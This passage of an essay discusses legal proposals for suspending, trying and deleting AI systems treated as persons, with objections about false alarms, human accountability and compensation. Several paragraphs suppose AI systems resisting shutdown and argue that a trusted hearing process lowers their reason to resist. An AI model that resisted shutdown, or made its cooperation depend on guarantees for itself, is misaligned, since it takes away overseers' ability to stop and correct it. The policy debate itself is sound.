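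If the AI had already caused serious harm, a trial with a higher standard of proof would follow the suspension. The court would revive an AI it found innocent and could alter, confine or delete one it found guilty. Deletion would have to meet the same standards as the death penalty, which many countries forbid.

This addresses much of Bengio's worry, since the hearing comes after the shutdown and can't delay it. Alexander and Simon add that an AI that trusts the process has less reason to resist, because a week of inactivity is a much smaller loss than deletion.

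### Objections to the proposal

The proposal protects the AI systems that least need to be shut down. Alexander and Simon would recognise an AI as a person only if it reliably followed moral principles and kept its promises. A system that can't be made to behave morally would probably not qualify, so the law could allow it to be switched off without a hearing. But the system would then have no guarantee that might persuade it to cooperate.

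False alarms are another problem. Suppose 10 of 100,000 AI persons become dangerous in a year, and the monitor catches nine of them but also flags 1% of the harmless ones, or about 1,000. Fewer than one in 100 of the suspended systems would then be dangerous. Alexander and Simon accept that predicting danger may be the most controversial part of their plan. Their reviews would correct many of these mistakes, but only if the board had enough staff to hear roughly 20 cases a week.

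Suspension may also harm an AI more than they acknowledge. They compare it to dreamless sleep and hold that the AI loses no future opportunities. But an AI suspended for ten years would lose its customers, and its projects would be out of date. They do recognise that indefinite suspension amounts to deletion, so they insist on regular reviews. Those reviews create a risk for humans, because a government that can't prove its case might have to restart a dangerous system.

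Pope Leo XIV objects to AI rights on broader grounds. On 30 October 2026 he told AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility, Catholic World News reported. Companies already have a reason to obscure it. Air Canada tried to deny responsibility for false information that its chatbot had given a customer, but had to pay him anyway. The airline would have had a stronger argument if the chatbot had been a legal person.

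A law could reduce this danger by requiring the developer to be tried alongside the AI, just as prosecutors can charge both a company and its managers. Alexander and Simon don't describe a parallel case against the developer, so the Pope's objection applies to their proposal as it stands. It applies even more strongly to Hallevy's, because deleting the AI could give the public a culprit while the people who built it carried on as before.

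### The people who lose the AI

Deleting an AI can hurt people who did nothing wrong more than it hurts the AI. Abbott and Sarch discuss Mulligan's example of a robot that is unique, or far more valuable than the harm it caused. Taking it away would burden its owner disproportionately. They reply that all punishment has this effect, since imprisoning a parent also harms the children. But a court often has no gentler way to stop a violent parent, whereas engineers may be able to repair a robot. Abbott and Sarch prefer reprogramming to destruction for this reason.

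They also suggest that anyone who operates an AI could pay into a fund in advance. Their funds would cover criminal liability and compensate victims of the crime, but would not compensate people who lose a system they rely on.

Suppose a court deletes a system that plans delivery routes. The owner loses €3 million, and 400 delivery firms spend €5,000 each on a replacement, for a total of €2 million. If the state compensates everyone, it pays €5 million, and the owner no longer has a financial reason to prevent the next offence. Compensating only the firms costs €2 million and keeps the owner's loss as a deterrent. If the country has 20,000 such systems and courts delete one a year, an annual levy of €100 per system would cover the firms' losses.

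The levy would make deletion fairer to the firms but no more sensible. If a repair costs €200,000 and works, deletion wastes almost €5 million to make a public statement. Someone who has talked to the same companion robot for ten years would also lose its memories of those conversations, which repaying the purchase price would not restore.

If the AI is a person, as in Alexander and Simon's proposal, nobody could own it, so nobody could claim compensation for lost property. The delivery firms would be like an employer whose best worker goes to prison, who normally gets no compensation. They would have a better claim if the court acquitted the AI after a long suspension, since many countries compensate people they have wrongly imprisoned. If the AI's memory were kept intact, the firms could also resume work with the same system. In the meantime, the court could let them use an earlier version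 without the suspected fault, which would cost much less than compensating them for months of missed deliveries.
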